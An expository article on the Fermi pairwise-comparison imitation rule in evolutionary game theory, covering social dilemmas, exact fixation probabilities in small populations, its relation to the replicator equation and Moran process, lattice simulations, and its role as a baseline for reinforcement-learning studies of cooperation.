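# The Fermi Imitation Rule in Evolutionary Game Theory and Its Use as a Baseline for Learning Models

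## Social dilemmas, copying and the Fermi rule

The Fermi rule is a formula for imitation in evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread through populations. In simulations where members of a population play a game repeatedly, a player sometimes compares its earnings with another's, and the rule gives the probability that it copies the other's strategy. That probability rises smoothly with how much more the other player earns, so a player usually copies someone who earns more and occasionally copies someone who earns less. Physicists and biologists have used the rule since the late 1990s, mainly to study when cooperation can survive among players who each gain by refusing to cooperate. In the 2020s, researchers who simulate players that learn from experience have also used it as a baseline for their own models.

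### Two social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse when all of them do so. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators each receive a reward R, and two defectors each receive a punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector receives T (the temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

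*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) uses a game in which a player facing a cooperator earns T = 4 by defecting and R = 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector earns P = 2 by defecting and S = 1 by cooperating. Defecting earns one point more in either case, so a player who cares only about its own score defects. Two such players earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

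The public goods game extends the problem to groups. Each of n players either pays one unit into a common pot (cooperates) or pays nothing (defects). An enhancement factor r multiplies the pot, and all n players share the result equally, including those who paid nothing. If n_C members of the group cooperate, the payoffs, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give them in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, are:

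cooperator: r·n_C/n − 1

defector: r·n_C/n

With five players and r = 3, if four players contribute one unit each, the pot grows from 4 to 12 and everyone receives 2.4. Each cooperator nets 1.4, while the defector keeps the full 2.4. If the defector also contributed, the pot would grow to 15 but the defector would net only 3 − 1 = 2, because each unit contributed returns just r/n = 0.6 to the contributor. Still, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does.

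The dilemma exists for any r between 1 and n. When r exceeds n, a player gets back more than one unit for each unit it contributes, so contributing is in its own interest. Even then, a defector finishes one unit ahead of the cooperators in its group, because all of them receive the same share and only the cooperators have contributed. This matters for any rule that compares one player with another.

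### From rational choice to spreading strategies

Classical game theory works out what a fully rational player would do, given the payoffs and what the other players can be expected to choose. In a single round of either game above, with r below n, such a player defects. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary game theory in 1973. It does not assume what Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, call "rational foresight". Instead, each player carries a strategy, such as "always cooperate", and strategies that earn more become more common, either because successful players have more offspring, who inherit their strategies, or because more players copy them.

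The basic equation of the field is the replicator equation. It applies to a population so large that chance averages out, and well mixed, meaning that every player is equally likely to meet every other. Let x_i be the share of players who use strategy i, π_i the average payoff of that strategy, and π̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π̄)

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In the prisoner's dilemma above, with half the population cooperating, cooperators average 2 points per encounter and defectors average 3. The population average is 2.5, so the share of cooperators changes at a rate of 0.5 × (2 − 2.5) = −0.25. Defectors earn one point more than cooperators at every mixture, and cooperators take about 4.6 units of time to fall from half of the population to one per cent. Over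 that time, the average payoff falls from 2.5 towards 2.

The replicator equation tracks the share of a population using each strategy, without representing individual players. A simulation of a few hundred players, each with its own neighbours, needs an update rule that specifies when and how each player changes strategy. Szabó and Fáth (2007) review many such rules in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. They point out that each rule simplifies a more complicated process, and that the right choice depends on the problem and is not dictated by any law of nature.

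### The rule step by step

A simulation under the Fermi rule repeats the following cycle.

1. The players play the game. In a well-mixed population everyone can meet everyone, and on a network each player meets its neighbours.
2. Each player adds up its payoffs.
3. The program draws one player at random, the focal player x, who may change strategy.
4. The program draws a second player at random, the role model y, from the rest of the population or from x's neighbours.
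5. The focal player compares the two totals, P_x and P_y. It copies the role model's strategy with the probability W below, and otherwise keeps its own.

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P_x − P_y)/K])

P with a subscript is a player's total payoff, not the punishment P of the prisoner's dilemma. The role model takes no action and loses nothing by being copied. If the two players already have the same strategy, copying changes nothing.

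K sets the noise, or how loosely copying follows payoffs. Many authors use its inverse, the selection intensity β = 1/K. The table gives the copying probabilities for two players who earn 3 and 2.

| K | β | Role model earns 3, focal player 2 | Role model earns 2, focal player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

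The last column shows how often players copy someone who earns less, which newcomers tend to find odd. At K = 0.1, a player copies someone who earns one point less about once in 22,000 comparisons, which hardly matters. At K = 1, it happens more than a quarter of the time. Szabó and Tőke (1998), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, included K "to permit irrational choices". As K grows without limit, every comparison approaches a coin toss and strategies drift at random. As K shrinks towards zero, players approach always copying higher earners and never copying lower ones. When P_x = P_y, the formula gives exactly one half at any K above zero.

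The formula uses only the difference between the payoffs, so adding 100 points to everybody's score has no effect. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing K by ten, so a value of K means little unless the size of the payoffs is known. In the prisoner's dilemma of Traulsen and colleagues, for example, each of N players meets all the others and receives the summed payoffs. With the payoffs above, a defector's total exceeds a cooperator's by N + 1 points, or 21 points in a population of 20. At K = 10, a cooperator copies a defector who is one point ahead with probability 0.52. With the same game and the same K, the probability rises to 0.89 if the defector is 21 points ahead.

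The parameter's names also cause confusion. Foster and colleagues call β the "choice intensity". *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to devices that jointly train a machine-learning model. It calls K the selection intensity, though a higher K makes selection weaker in its formula, as in the one above.

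When selection is weak, the rule approximates the replicator equation. In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, the numbers can change only when a cooperator and a defector are drawn together, which happens with probability proportional to x(1 − x). The probability that the defector copies the cooperator, minus the probability that the cooperator copies the defector, is tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2], where π_C and π_D are the payoffs of the two types. For small β, this hyperbolic tangent is nearly equal to β(π_C − π_D)/2. The share of cooperators then changes in proportion to x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D), which is the replicator equation for two strategies, slowed by a constant factor. For large β, the hyperbolic tangent levels off at 1, so a strategy that leads by ten points spreads hardly faster than one that leads by a single point. Traulsen and colleagues derived this link, along with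 a random term for finite populations that shrinks as the population grows.

### What a player must know, and what the rule leaves out

The focal player needs to know only its own payoff and the role model's payoff and strategy. It does not need to know the rules of the game, the payoffs of any other strategy or what the rest of the population is doing. Szabó and Tőke remarked that their players need less intelligence than those of earlier lattice models, who had to survey all their neighbours. However, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, object that people commonly see what others do but not what they earn, and that a model in which everyone discloses payoffs is often unrealistic.

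The focal player compares only current total payoffs. It ignores how well its strategy did in earlier rounds and doesn't predict what it will earn after switching. In the lattice game of Szabó and Tőke, each player plays against its four neighbours and itself, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and T = b. Suppose b = 1.4 and a single defector sits among cooperators. The defector earns 4 × 1.4 = 5.6, and a cooperator next to it earns 4. At low noise, the cooperator will almost certainly copy the defector. The two defectors then earn nothing from each other, so each earns only 3 × 1.4 = 4.2. The copier therefore earns less than the 5.6 it observed, and it also lowers the payoff of the player it copied.

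In that example the copier still gains a little, but a player who copies based on someone else's payoff can also end up worse off. Foster and colleagues note that this can happen when players differ, for instance in how much they contribute, because an action that pays one player well may pay another badly.

The Fermi rule is also "non-innovative", Szabó and Fáth's term for rules under which a player can only adopt a strategy that someone else is already using. Once cooperation or defection has disappeared from the population, copying cannot bring it back. In a finite population with no other source of change, one strategy therefore eventually takes over, which is called fixation, although this can take extremely long. Modellers can add random mutation to let lost strategies return. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* (2022), the focal player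 switches to a randomly selected strategy with a small probability μ and otherwise uses the Fermi comparison.

### Where the rule came from

The curve was used in physics before it was used in game theory. In physics, the Fermi distribution gives the probability that a particle such as an electron occupies a state of a given energy. The probability drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the energy rises past a certain level, and the temperature sets how gradual the drop is. In the imitation rule, a difference in payoffs replaces the difference in energy, and K replaces the temperature. Roy Glauber used a curve of the same shape in 1963 in a model of a magnet, where each atomic spin flips with a probability that depends on the resulting change in energy.

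The economist Lawrence Blume applied such a curve to games in 1993, but Blume's players compare their own options instead of copying others. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, a sequel, sets out the lattice model again. At random moments, each player considers what each of its possible actions would earn against its neighbours' current choices. In the sequel, it picks the best one. In the noisy version, which economists call the logit rule, it picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(U/K), where U is what that action would earn. With two actions, this reduces to the same formula as the Fermi rule, except that it compares the player's present payoff with the payoff it would get by switching.

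The two rules give different probabilities in the public goods example with r = 3, where four players contribute and one defects. Under the Fermi rule, the defector compares its 2.4 with a cooperator's 1.4, and at K = 0.5 it switches to cooperation with probability 0.12. Under Blume's rule, it compares its 2.4 with the 2 it would earn by contributing, and switches with probability 0.31. Later authors call this kind of updating introspection. Introspection can also revive a strategy that nobody is using, because the player considers all its options, not just those it sees others using.

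In 1998, Szabó and Tőke turned the curve into a rule for copying. They started from a lattice model by Martin Nowak and Robert May, in which every player adopts the strategy of its highest-earning neighbour with no randomness, and replaced that rule with one that compares two players. They said they chose the new rule partly because it suited an approximation method from statistical physics that they wanted to apply. They offered no observations of how people or animals choose whom to copy.

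The name "pairwise comparison" comes from Traulsen and colleagues, who moved the rule from the lattice to a finite well-mixed population in 2006 and called β an inverse temperature. Some later texts, including *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics*, a chapter of Vince Knight's online textbook, credit them with the rule itself, although the formula had appeared in Szabó and Tőke's paper eight years earlier.

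### Reinforcement learning and the choice of a baseline

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program tries actions and becomes more or less likely to repeat them depending on the rewards it receives. The review by Zheng and colleagues lists four ingredients: a policy, which determines what the player does in each situation; a reward, which is the immediate result; a value function, which estimates long-run reward; and an environment, which in a game consists largely of the other players. In Q-learning, a common form, the value function is a table of estimates that the player revises after every round. Such a learner needs a record of its own past but no information about anyone else's payoff, and it can be built to give weight to future rewards. The Fermi player, by contrast, compares its payoff with another player's and generally has no memory or foresight.

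When researchers put such learners into a social dilemma and find that, say, 60 per cent of them cooperate, they cannot tell from that figure alone whether it is due to the learning or whether the game would produce it under almost any update rule. So they also run a baseline, a second model with the same game and a simpler or better-known rule, and compare the results. (In some reinforcement-learning algorithms, "baseline" instead means a quantity subtracted to steady the learning process.) The comparison isolates the effect of learning only to the extent that the two models match in everything else: the network, the way payoffs are added up, the timing of updates and the chance of random moves.

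Several recent papers use the Fermi rule as a baseline, including Zheng and colleagues' 2024 study of Q-learning. *TUC-PPO* (2025) and *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026) train players with neural networks and compare their own algorithms with both the Fermi rule and Q-learning.

Modellers give mostly practical reasons for using the rule. Traulsen and colleagues valued it because a single parameter covers the whole range from random drift to strict copying, where earlier models had each dealt with one part of it. The rule also let them derive a closed formula for the probability of fixation at any intensity of selection, so a simulation can be checked against an exact result. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2013) gives a related reason for preferring pairwise comparison to the Moran process, a standard model from biology in which players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. Only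 payoff differences matter in pairwise comparison, so a game with two strategies requires two parameters instead of the Moran process's four, which makes the mathematics easier.

Researchers working on lattices can also compare their results with many earlier ones. By 2024 others had studied the public goods game under the Fermi rule so extensively that Zheng and colleagues left out the details of that simulation and referred readers to the earlier papers. Their copying players began to cooperate at about the same enhancement factor as in those papers, which is some assurance that they had set up the lattice and the payoffs correctly before adding learning.

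## Exact results for a small well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population with two strategies, the number of cooperators fully describes the state of the simulation. Each comparison under the Fermi rule changes that number by at most one, and without mutation the process ends in fixation, with either no cooperators or only cooperators. In 2006 Traulsen and colleagues calculated the probability that cooperators take over from any starting number and at any selection intensity. For a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, this probability can be worked out on a pocket calculator.

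### The odds of a single step

Suppose that j of the N players cooperate. Nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator meets j − 1 other cooperators and N − j defectors, while a defector meets j cooperators and N − j − 1 other defectors. Their total payoffs are:

π_C = (j − 1)R + (N − j)S

π_D = jT + (N − j − 1)P

The number of cooperators rises by one if the focal player is a defector, the role model is a cooperator and the focal player copies. It falls by one if a cooperator copies a defector. The probabilities of these two events are:

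Up(j) = (j/N) · ((N − j)/N) · 1/(1 + exp[−β(π_C − π_D)])

Down(j) = (j/N) · ((N − j)/N) · 1/(1 + exp[β(π_C − π_D)])

The first two factors are the chances of drawing one player of each type. (If the role model must be a different player from the focal one, one N becomes N − 1, which makes no difference to what follows.) Those factors are the same in both lines, so they cancel when one divides Down by Up. Writing z for β(π_C − π_D), the ratio is (1 + e^−z)/(1 + e^z). The numerator equals e^−z(e^z + 1), and therefore

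γ_j = Down(j)/Up(j) = exp[−β(π_C − π_D)]

When defectors' payoff exceeds cooperators' by Δ, the number of cooperators is e^(βΔ) times as likely to fall as to rise.

### From single steps to fixation

Let φ_j be the probability that cooperators eventually take over when there are j of them. After one comparison the population has j + 1, j − 1 or still j cooperators, so φ_j must be the average of the three corresponding probabilities:

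φ_j = Up(j)·φ_(j+1) + Down(j)·φ_(j−1) + (1 − Up(j) − Down(j))·φ_j

Rearranging this gives φ_(j+1) − φ_j = γ_j(φ_j − φ_(j−1)). Each increment in the fixation probability is thus γ_j times the one before it. All N increments together must add up to 1, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, write out the steps. With G_0 = 1 and G_i = γ_1·γ_2·…·γ_i, the result is

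φ_k = (G_0 + G_1 + … + G_(k−1)) / (G_0 + G_1 + … + G_(N−1))

This formula holds for any process in which the number of cooperators changes by at most one at a time. For most update rules, the products G_i are hard to simplify, so modellers have had to assume weak selection. Under the Fermi rule, each γ_j is an exponential, so multiplying them means adding their exponents. In a two-player game, the payoff difference is linear in j, so the sum of the exponents is quadratic in i. The fixation probability is then a ratio of two sums of exponentials, and the derivation does not require β to be small.

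Traulsen and colleagues then replaced the sums with integrals, which gives a closed expression in terms of the error function (the integral of a bell curve). The approximation error shrinks as 1/N². Even with 20 players, the curve passed through their simulation results, each from 10,000 runs.

Modellers still use the exponential formula with the sums. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* starts with a population in which everyone always defects and lets one player switch to a random alternative strategy. The formula then gives the probability that that strategy takes over, so there is no need to simulate the individual comparisons.

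### The prisoner's dilemma by hand

In the prisoner's dilemma of Traulsen and colleagues (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 2) with 20 players, a cooperator's total is 2j + 17 and a defector's is 2j + 38. The defectors' lead of 21 points is the same whatever the number of cooperators, so γ_j is always e^(21β), and the sums in the fixation formula are geometric series:

φ_k = (e^(21βk) − 1) / (e^(21βN) − 1)

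The result is exact and requires no integral. For β = 0.01 and a single cooperator, the numerator is e^0.21 − 1 = 0.234 and the denominator is e^4.2 − 1 = 65.7, so the cooperator's strategy takes over with probability 0.0036. The table gives the probabilities for other cases. Its first row is pure drift, where payoffs have no influence and φ_k = k/N.

| β | 1 cooperator | 10 cooperators | 19 cooperators |
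|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.12 |

At β = 0.01, a cooperator copies a defector with probability 0.55, and a defector copies a cooperator with probability 0.45. This bias is small, but it acts at every step. The number of cooperators changes like the chips of a gambler who wins each one-chip bet with probability 0.45 and plays until he has 20 chips or none. Cooperators who start as half the population take over about one time in nine. At β = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.89 and 0.11, and a lone defector among 19 cooperators takes over almost nine times in ten.

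β = 0.01 may look like weak selection, but what matters is β multiplied by the payoff lead and by the population size, which here comes to 4.2. In *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, a companion paper of 2007, Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak give the usual weak-selection approximation, which keeps only the term proportional to β. For a single cooperator at β = 0.001 it yields 0.040, close to the exact 0.041. At β = 0.01 it yields −0.05, which is not a probability at all.

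The way a modeller calculates payoffs matters just as much. Many later papers use a player's average payoff per encounter instead of the total. In this game, averaging divides the defectors' lead by 19, from 21 points to about 1.1. With β still at 0.01, this raises the probability that a single cooperator takes over from 0.0036 to 0.045, and the probability that ten cooperators do from 0.11 to 0.47.

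### The stag hunt and the snowdrift game

Rearranging the same four payoffs produces two other dilemmas. In the stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), a player does best by copying the other player's choice. Cooperators earn more than defectors when there are more than 11 cooperators, and less when there are fewer than 11. In an infinite population, the replicator equation predicts that everyone ends up cooperating if more than half the population cooperates at the start, and that everyone ends up defecting if less than half does.

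With 20 players the divide is less sharp, though it sharpens as β increases. At β = 0.01, the fixation formula gives five cooperators a 16 per cent chance of taking over and 15 cooperators a 78 per cent chance. At β = 0.1, these chances are 0.3 per cent and 96 per cent. With 11 cooperators at the start, the chance is close to 50 per cent at both values of β.

In the snowdrift game (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2, P = 1), a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does. Cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rare and less when they are common, and the two types earn the same when there are nine cooperators. Under the replicator equation, the two types coexist forever, but in a finite population without mutation, one of them eventually reaches fixation.

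Traulsen and colleagues found that the starting number of cooperators then hardly matters. Between about 5 and 15 cooperators, the probability that cooperation takes over is nearly constant, at around 15 per cent for β = 0.05 and around 2 per cent for β = 0.1. This is because the population first moves to the mixture of nine cooperators and fluctuates around it, wherever in that range it started. From there, it must move 11 steps against the bias to reach full cooperation, but only nine to reach full defection. Stronger selection makes both escapes from the mixture rarer, especially the longer one, so cooperation is less likely to take over.

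Which strategy benefits depends on the mixture at which both earn the same. The 2007 paper uses a snowdrift game in which both players receive a benefit of 1 if at least one cooperates, and cooperators bear a cost of 0.5, which they split if both cooperate. In a large population, the two strategies earn the same when two thirds of players cooperate. This mixture is closer to full cooperation than to full defection, so under strong selection even a single cooperator's strategy is almost certain to take over.

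An almost certain outcome can still take a very long time to arrive. For that game, with 20 players and β = 1, Traulsen and colleagues calculated an average fixation time of the order of 10⁹ comparisons, or tens of millions for each player. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2008) gives the averages under pure drift. For a population of 20, these come to about 142 comparisons until a lone mutant's strategy either vanishes or takes over, and 760 when it takes over. In the snowdrift game, the time grows exponentially with both the population size and β. A simulation that stops after a million comparisons will appear to show stable coexistence, even though the fixation formula correctly predicts that one strategy will take over.

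The 2007 paper also reports simulated distributions of fixation times. In the snowdrift game, the distribution was so flat that the average fixation time had little predictive value. In the prisoner's dilemma, the times clustered much more closely, and stronger selection made fixation faster.

A lone cooperator whose strategy takes over needs, on average, as many comparisons as a lone defector whose strategy takes over. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) cites earlier proofs that this holds for every two-player game with two strategies and at every selection intensity. In the prisoner's dilemma above, at β = 0.01, the average times are equal even though the defector succeeds 54 times as often as the cooperator. The average covers only successful runs, and a cooperator that succeeds against the odds must have had a quick run of luck.

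### Large populations and the replicator equation

For large N it is easier to follow the share of cooperators, x = j/N. Subtracting Down from Up gives the hyperbolic-tangent term introduced earlier, and adding them gives x(1 − x), which sets the size of the random fluctuations. Traulsen and colleagues combine the two into one equation, with time measured in units of N comparisons:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(π_C − π_D)/2] + √(x(1 − x)/N) · ξ

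Here ξ is random noise with variance one. The noise term does not depend on payoffs, and it halves when the population quadruples. In an infinite population only the first term remains.

That term closely matches the replicator equation when β(π_C − π_D)/2 is small. With a lead of 21 points and β = 0.01, this quantity is 0.105 and its hyperbolic tangent is 0.1046, so the replicator equation is an excellent approximation. At β = 0.1, the quantity is 1.05 and its hyperbolic tangent is 0.78. At β = 1, they are 10.5 and about 1, so the replicator equation overstates the speed of change about tenfold.

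A large population is therefore not enough to approach the replicator equation. If players add up their payoffs over all encounters, defectors in this prisoner's dilemma lead by N + 1 points, which is 2,001 points with 2,000 players. At β = 0.01, the hyperbolic tangent is then practically 1. With summed payoffs, a modeller has to reduce β faster than the population grows to approach the replicator equation. With average payoffs, the lead approaches one point as the population grows, so a small, fixed β is sufficient.

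Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, states that a nonlinear rule such as Fermi's does not lead to the replicator equation in an infinite population. This objection is correct for the model of Traulsen and colleagues, but it matters little there. The hyperbolic tangent always has the same sign as the payoff difference, so the population moves in the same direction as under the replicator equation and comes to rest at the same points, although its speed differs.

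The objection is stronger in Fontanari's own setting, where each player plays one game against a random opponent and then compares that single result with someone else's. Players of the same strategy can then earn different amounts, and averaging a nonlinear copying probability over those amounts generally gives a different value from applying it to the average payoffs. In the snowdrift game of the 2007 paper, for example, the replicator equation predicts two thirds cooperators. A cooperator earns 0.75 or 0.5 depending on the opponent, and a defector earns 1 or 0. At very high β, copying depends only on which payoff is larger, so a defector that met a cooperator does better than every cooperator, and a defector that met another defector does worse. The share of cooperators therefore settles at one half, where these two kinds of defector are equally common. A copying probability proportional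 to the payoff difference avoids this shift, and Fontanari proves that it gives the replicator equation even if players copy only those who earn more.

### How special is the S-shaped curve?

Szabó and Tőke chose the Fermi curve partly for mathematical convenience, so it is fair to ask how much the results depend on it. Wu and colleagues replaced it in 2010 with a general function g(βΔ), where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the focal player's. They required g to be smooth at zero, never to decrease, and to give a positive probability of copying when payoffs are equal. They then expanded the probability that a single mutant takes over in powers of β:

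φ_1 ≈ 1/N + C_1·β + C_2·β²

The shape of the curve affects C_1 only through s = 2g′(0)/g(0), where g′(0) is the slope at zero, and C_2 only through s². Multiplying β by a constant therefore makes any two such rules with nonzero s agree up to second order, with differences beginning at the β³ term.

A straight line illustrates this. Suppose that a player copies with probability 1/2 + βΔ/4, which has the same height and slope at zero as the Fermi curve. In the prisoner's dilemma, with z = 21β, the ratio of falls to rises is now (1 + z/2)/(1 − z/2) instead of e^z. Written out as series, the two are:

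straight line: 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/4 + …

Fermi: 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 + …

The Fermi rule and the linear rule give almost the same results at β = 0.01, where 19 cooperators facing one defector take over with probability 0.81 under both. At β = 0.09, the probability is 0.15 under the Fermi rule and 0.03 under the linear rule. Just above β = 0.095, the linear rule starts to give copying probabilities below zero and above one, so the modeller has to cap them at those limits.

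The conditions of the theorem exclude some common rules. If players never copy anyone who earns the same or less, g(0) is zero and there is no weak-selection limit, because a well-mixed population with two payoff levels can move only towards the strategy with the higher payoff. Wu and colleagues also constructed a smooth exception by putting the cube of the payoff difference into the Fermi formula. That curve is flat at zero, so s = 0 and the game first affects fixation at order β³.

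The exception fails the condition of a well-known result, the one-third rule, which applies to games like the stag hunt, where each strategy does best against itself. Under weak selection in a large population, a lone mutant's strategy takes over more often than under drift if it needs less than one third of the population to earn the higher payoff. Traulsen and Hauert explain that a mutant meets its own type about one third of the time over the course of an invasion. In the stag hunt above, cooperators need about half the population, so a lone cooperator at β = 0.01 takes over with probability 0.022 instead of the 0.05 expected from drift.

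For fixation times, rescaling β makes the update rules agree only to first order, because the second-order term also depends on how the curve bends at zero, and in general no rescaling removes that dependence. A more serious limit is that weak-selection results generally fail to carry over even to moderate intensities once a game has more than two strategies or more than two players, as *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* proves. The public goods game usually has more than two players, so agreement among update rules at very small β is poor evidence that they will agree at the intensities that simulations use.

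### The Moran process

In the Moran process, the main alternative to copying, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness is usually 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. The probability that the number of cooperators falls, divided by the probability that it rises, equals the fitness of a defector divided by that of a cooperator. For small w this ratio is approximately 1 − w(π_C − π_D). The Fermi rule has the same approximation with β in place of w, so the two processes have the same fixation probabilities under weak selection.

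At higher selection intensities, the Fermi rule and the Moran process give different fixation probabilities, because selection in the Moran process depends on payoff ratios and reaches its maximum strength at w = 1, where fitness equals payoff. In the 20-player prisoner's dilemma, a defector's fitness is then 2.1 times a cooperator's when there is one cooperator, and only 1.4 times when there are 19. With these ratios, the general fixation formula gives 19 cooperators a 71 per cent chance of eliminating the last defector. Under the Fermi rule, that chance is 12 per cent at β = 0.1 and approaches zero as β grows.

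Because the Moran process uses fitness ratios, it is also sensitive to a constant added to every payoff, which has no effect under the Fermi rule. Adding 100 points to every payoff makes everyone's fitness nearly equal and brings the Moran process close to pure drift. Fitness also cannot be negative, which is inconvenient in a public goods game, where a cooperator may contribute more than it gets back.

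Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, asked whether some other formula for fitness could make the two approaches match at every intensity. They first considered games in which each strategy has a constant payoff. In these games, the two processes have equal fixation probabilities only if their ratios of falls to rises are equal. If copying depends on payoff differences, this ratio depends only on the difference between the two payoffs, so the ratio of the two fitnesses must also depend only on that difference. Exponential functions are the only smooth functions with this property, so fitness must be proportional to exp(βπ).

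This in turn restricts the copying rule. The probability of copying someone who leads by a given amount, divided by the probability of copying someone who trails by that amount, must be an exponential function of the lead. If the two probabilities also add up to one, the rule must be the Fermi rule. Under these assumptions, the Fermi rule and exponential fitness are therefore the only pair that agree for all two-strategy games and all intensities.

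Ordinary linear fitness also has a matching copying rule, in which the focal player copies with a probability equal to the role model's fitness divided by the sum of both players' fitnesses. Its results can differ greatly from those of the Fermi rule. If a lone mutant always earns twice as much as everyone else, its strategy takes over about half the time under this rule when fitness equals payoff, but every time under the Fermi rule with very large β.

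The two processes in the one matching pair agree only on which strategy wins. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, an earlier version of the same work, show that the average speed at which the number of cooperators changes cannot be the same in both processes for all games. In the Moran process, this speed depends on the population's average fitness, which pairwise comparison does not involve. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, find the same factor in their equation for an infinite population, where it changes only the speed and not the resting points.

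All these differences arise in the simplest setting, where everyone can meet everyone, and networks add more. Wu and colleagues (2010) point to two versions of the Moran process, one in which birth comes first and one in which death comes first. The two are identical in a well-mixed population, but in a prisoner's dilemma on a network under weak selection, cooperation can gain an advantage only if death comes first.

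## The rule on a square lattice

In a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, defectors always earn more, because both types meet cooperators about equally often. On a lattice, each player meets only its neighbours and copies only from them, so strategies spread from one site to the next and cooperators end up beside other cooperators. These cooperators then receive more cooperation than defectors do, and some earn more than defectors even though cooperating reduces their own payoff. Cooperation can survive this way, and modellers call the effect network reciprocity. Its strength under the Fermi rule depends heavily on K and on easily overlooked details, such as whether each player also plays against itself.

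### One Monte Carlo step

Szabó and Tőke used square lattices of 200 to 1,000 sites a side and joined opposite edges so that no player sat on a border. Each player started as a cooperator or a defector at random. The payoffs were R = 1, T = b and P = S = 0. Later authors call this game the weak prisoner's dilemma because a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating.

The program then repeatedly draws a random player x and one of x's four neighbours, y, adds up both players' payoffs, and lets x copy y with the Fermi probability. On a square lattice, x and y have no neighbours in common, so y's total depends on three players who do not play against x. If x switches, the program updates the payoffs before the next draw.

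One Monte Carlo step consists of as many draws as there are players, so each player gets one chance to switch on average. After many steps, the share of cooperators settles around a steady value, which the modeller estimates by averaging the share over further steps.

The self-play in Szabó and Tőke's game gives a cooperator one extra point and a defector nothing. Most later studies leave it out, as do the examples below unless noted.

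### Payoffs at the edge of a cluster

Suppose that b = 1.05 and that a straight border separates a large block of cooperators from a large block of defectors. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector opposite has only one and earns 1.05. At K = 0.1, the defector is almost certain to copy the cooperator when it compares payoffs with it, and the cooperator almost never copies the defector.

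The new cooperator sticks out from the block with a single cooperating neighbour behind it, so it earns only 1. The defectors on either side of it now have two cooperating neighbours each and earn 2.1, so the newcomer will probably defect again if it compares itself with one of them. But each of those defectors also has a cooperator behind it who earns 3, and may copy that player first. If one does, the two new cooperators are neighbours and earn 2 each, slightly less than the 2.1 earned by the defectors at either end of the pair.

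Defectors do better where the border is ragged. A defector there can have cooperators on three sides and earn 3.15, while those cooperators earn at most 3.

### From a random start

Large blocks of cooperators are rare when half the players cooperate at random. In a neighbouring pair of one cooperator and one defector, the cooperator has 1.5 cooperating neighbours on average, but the defector has 2.5 because one of its neighbours is the cooperator. With b = 1.05, the defector earns about 2.6 and the cooperator 1.5, so cooperation falls at first. The remaining cooperators are mostly in clusters, which then grow, if conditions allow, until gains and losses along their borders balance.

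Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, describe this fall and recovery as typical. They also found the reverse in public goods games with very large groups. With 445 players per group, cooperators first took over most of the lattice, but the few remaining defectors then earned so much that their strategy spread and eliminated cooperation.

Cooperation recovers only if some clusters of cooperators are large enough to grow. *Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) placed single clusters of cooperators among defectors in a low-noise public goods game with r = 4. On the square lattice, clusters of three or fewer cooperators always died out. From a random start with 50 per cent cooperators, cooperation settled at 54 per cent, but it did not survive from a start with 10 per cent. The final level hardly depends on the starting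 level as long as some large clusters form by chance. A small lattice may have no large clusters, and can lose its last cooperators when cooperation is at its lowest.

### Temptation and noise

The critical temptation is the value of b above which cooperators die out. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki measured it for many values of K, on lattices of up to 2,000 sites a side, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005). On the square lattice, the critical temptation is highest at about K = 0.32 and falls towards 1 as K approaches zero or infinity. If b is below this maximum, raising K from zero therefore first lets cooperators survive and later eliminates them again.

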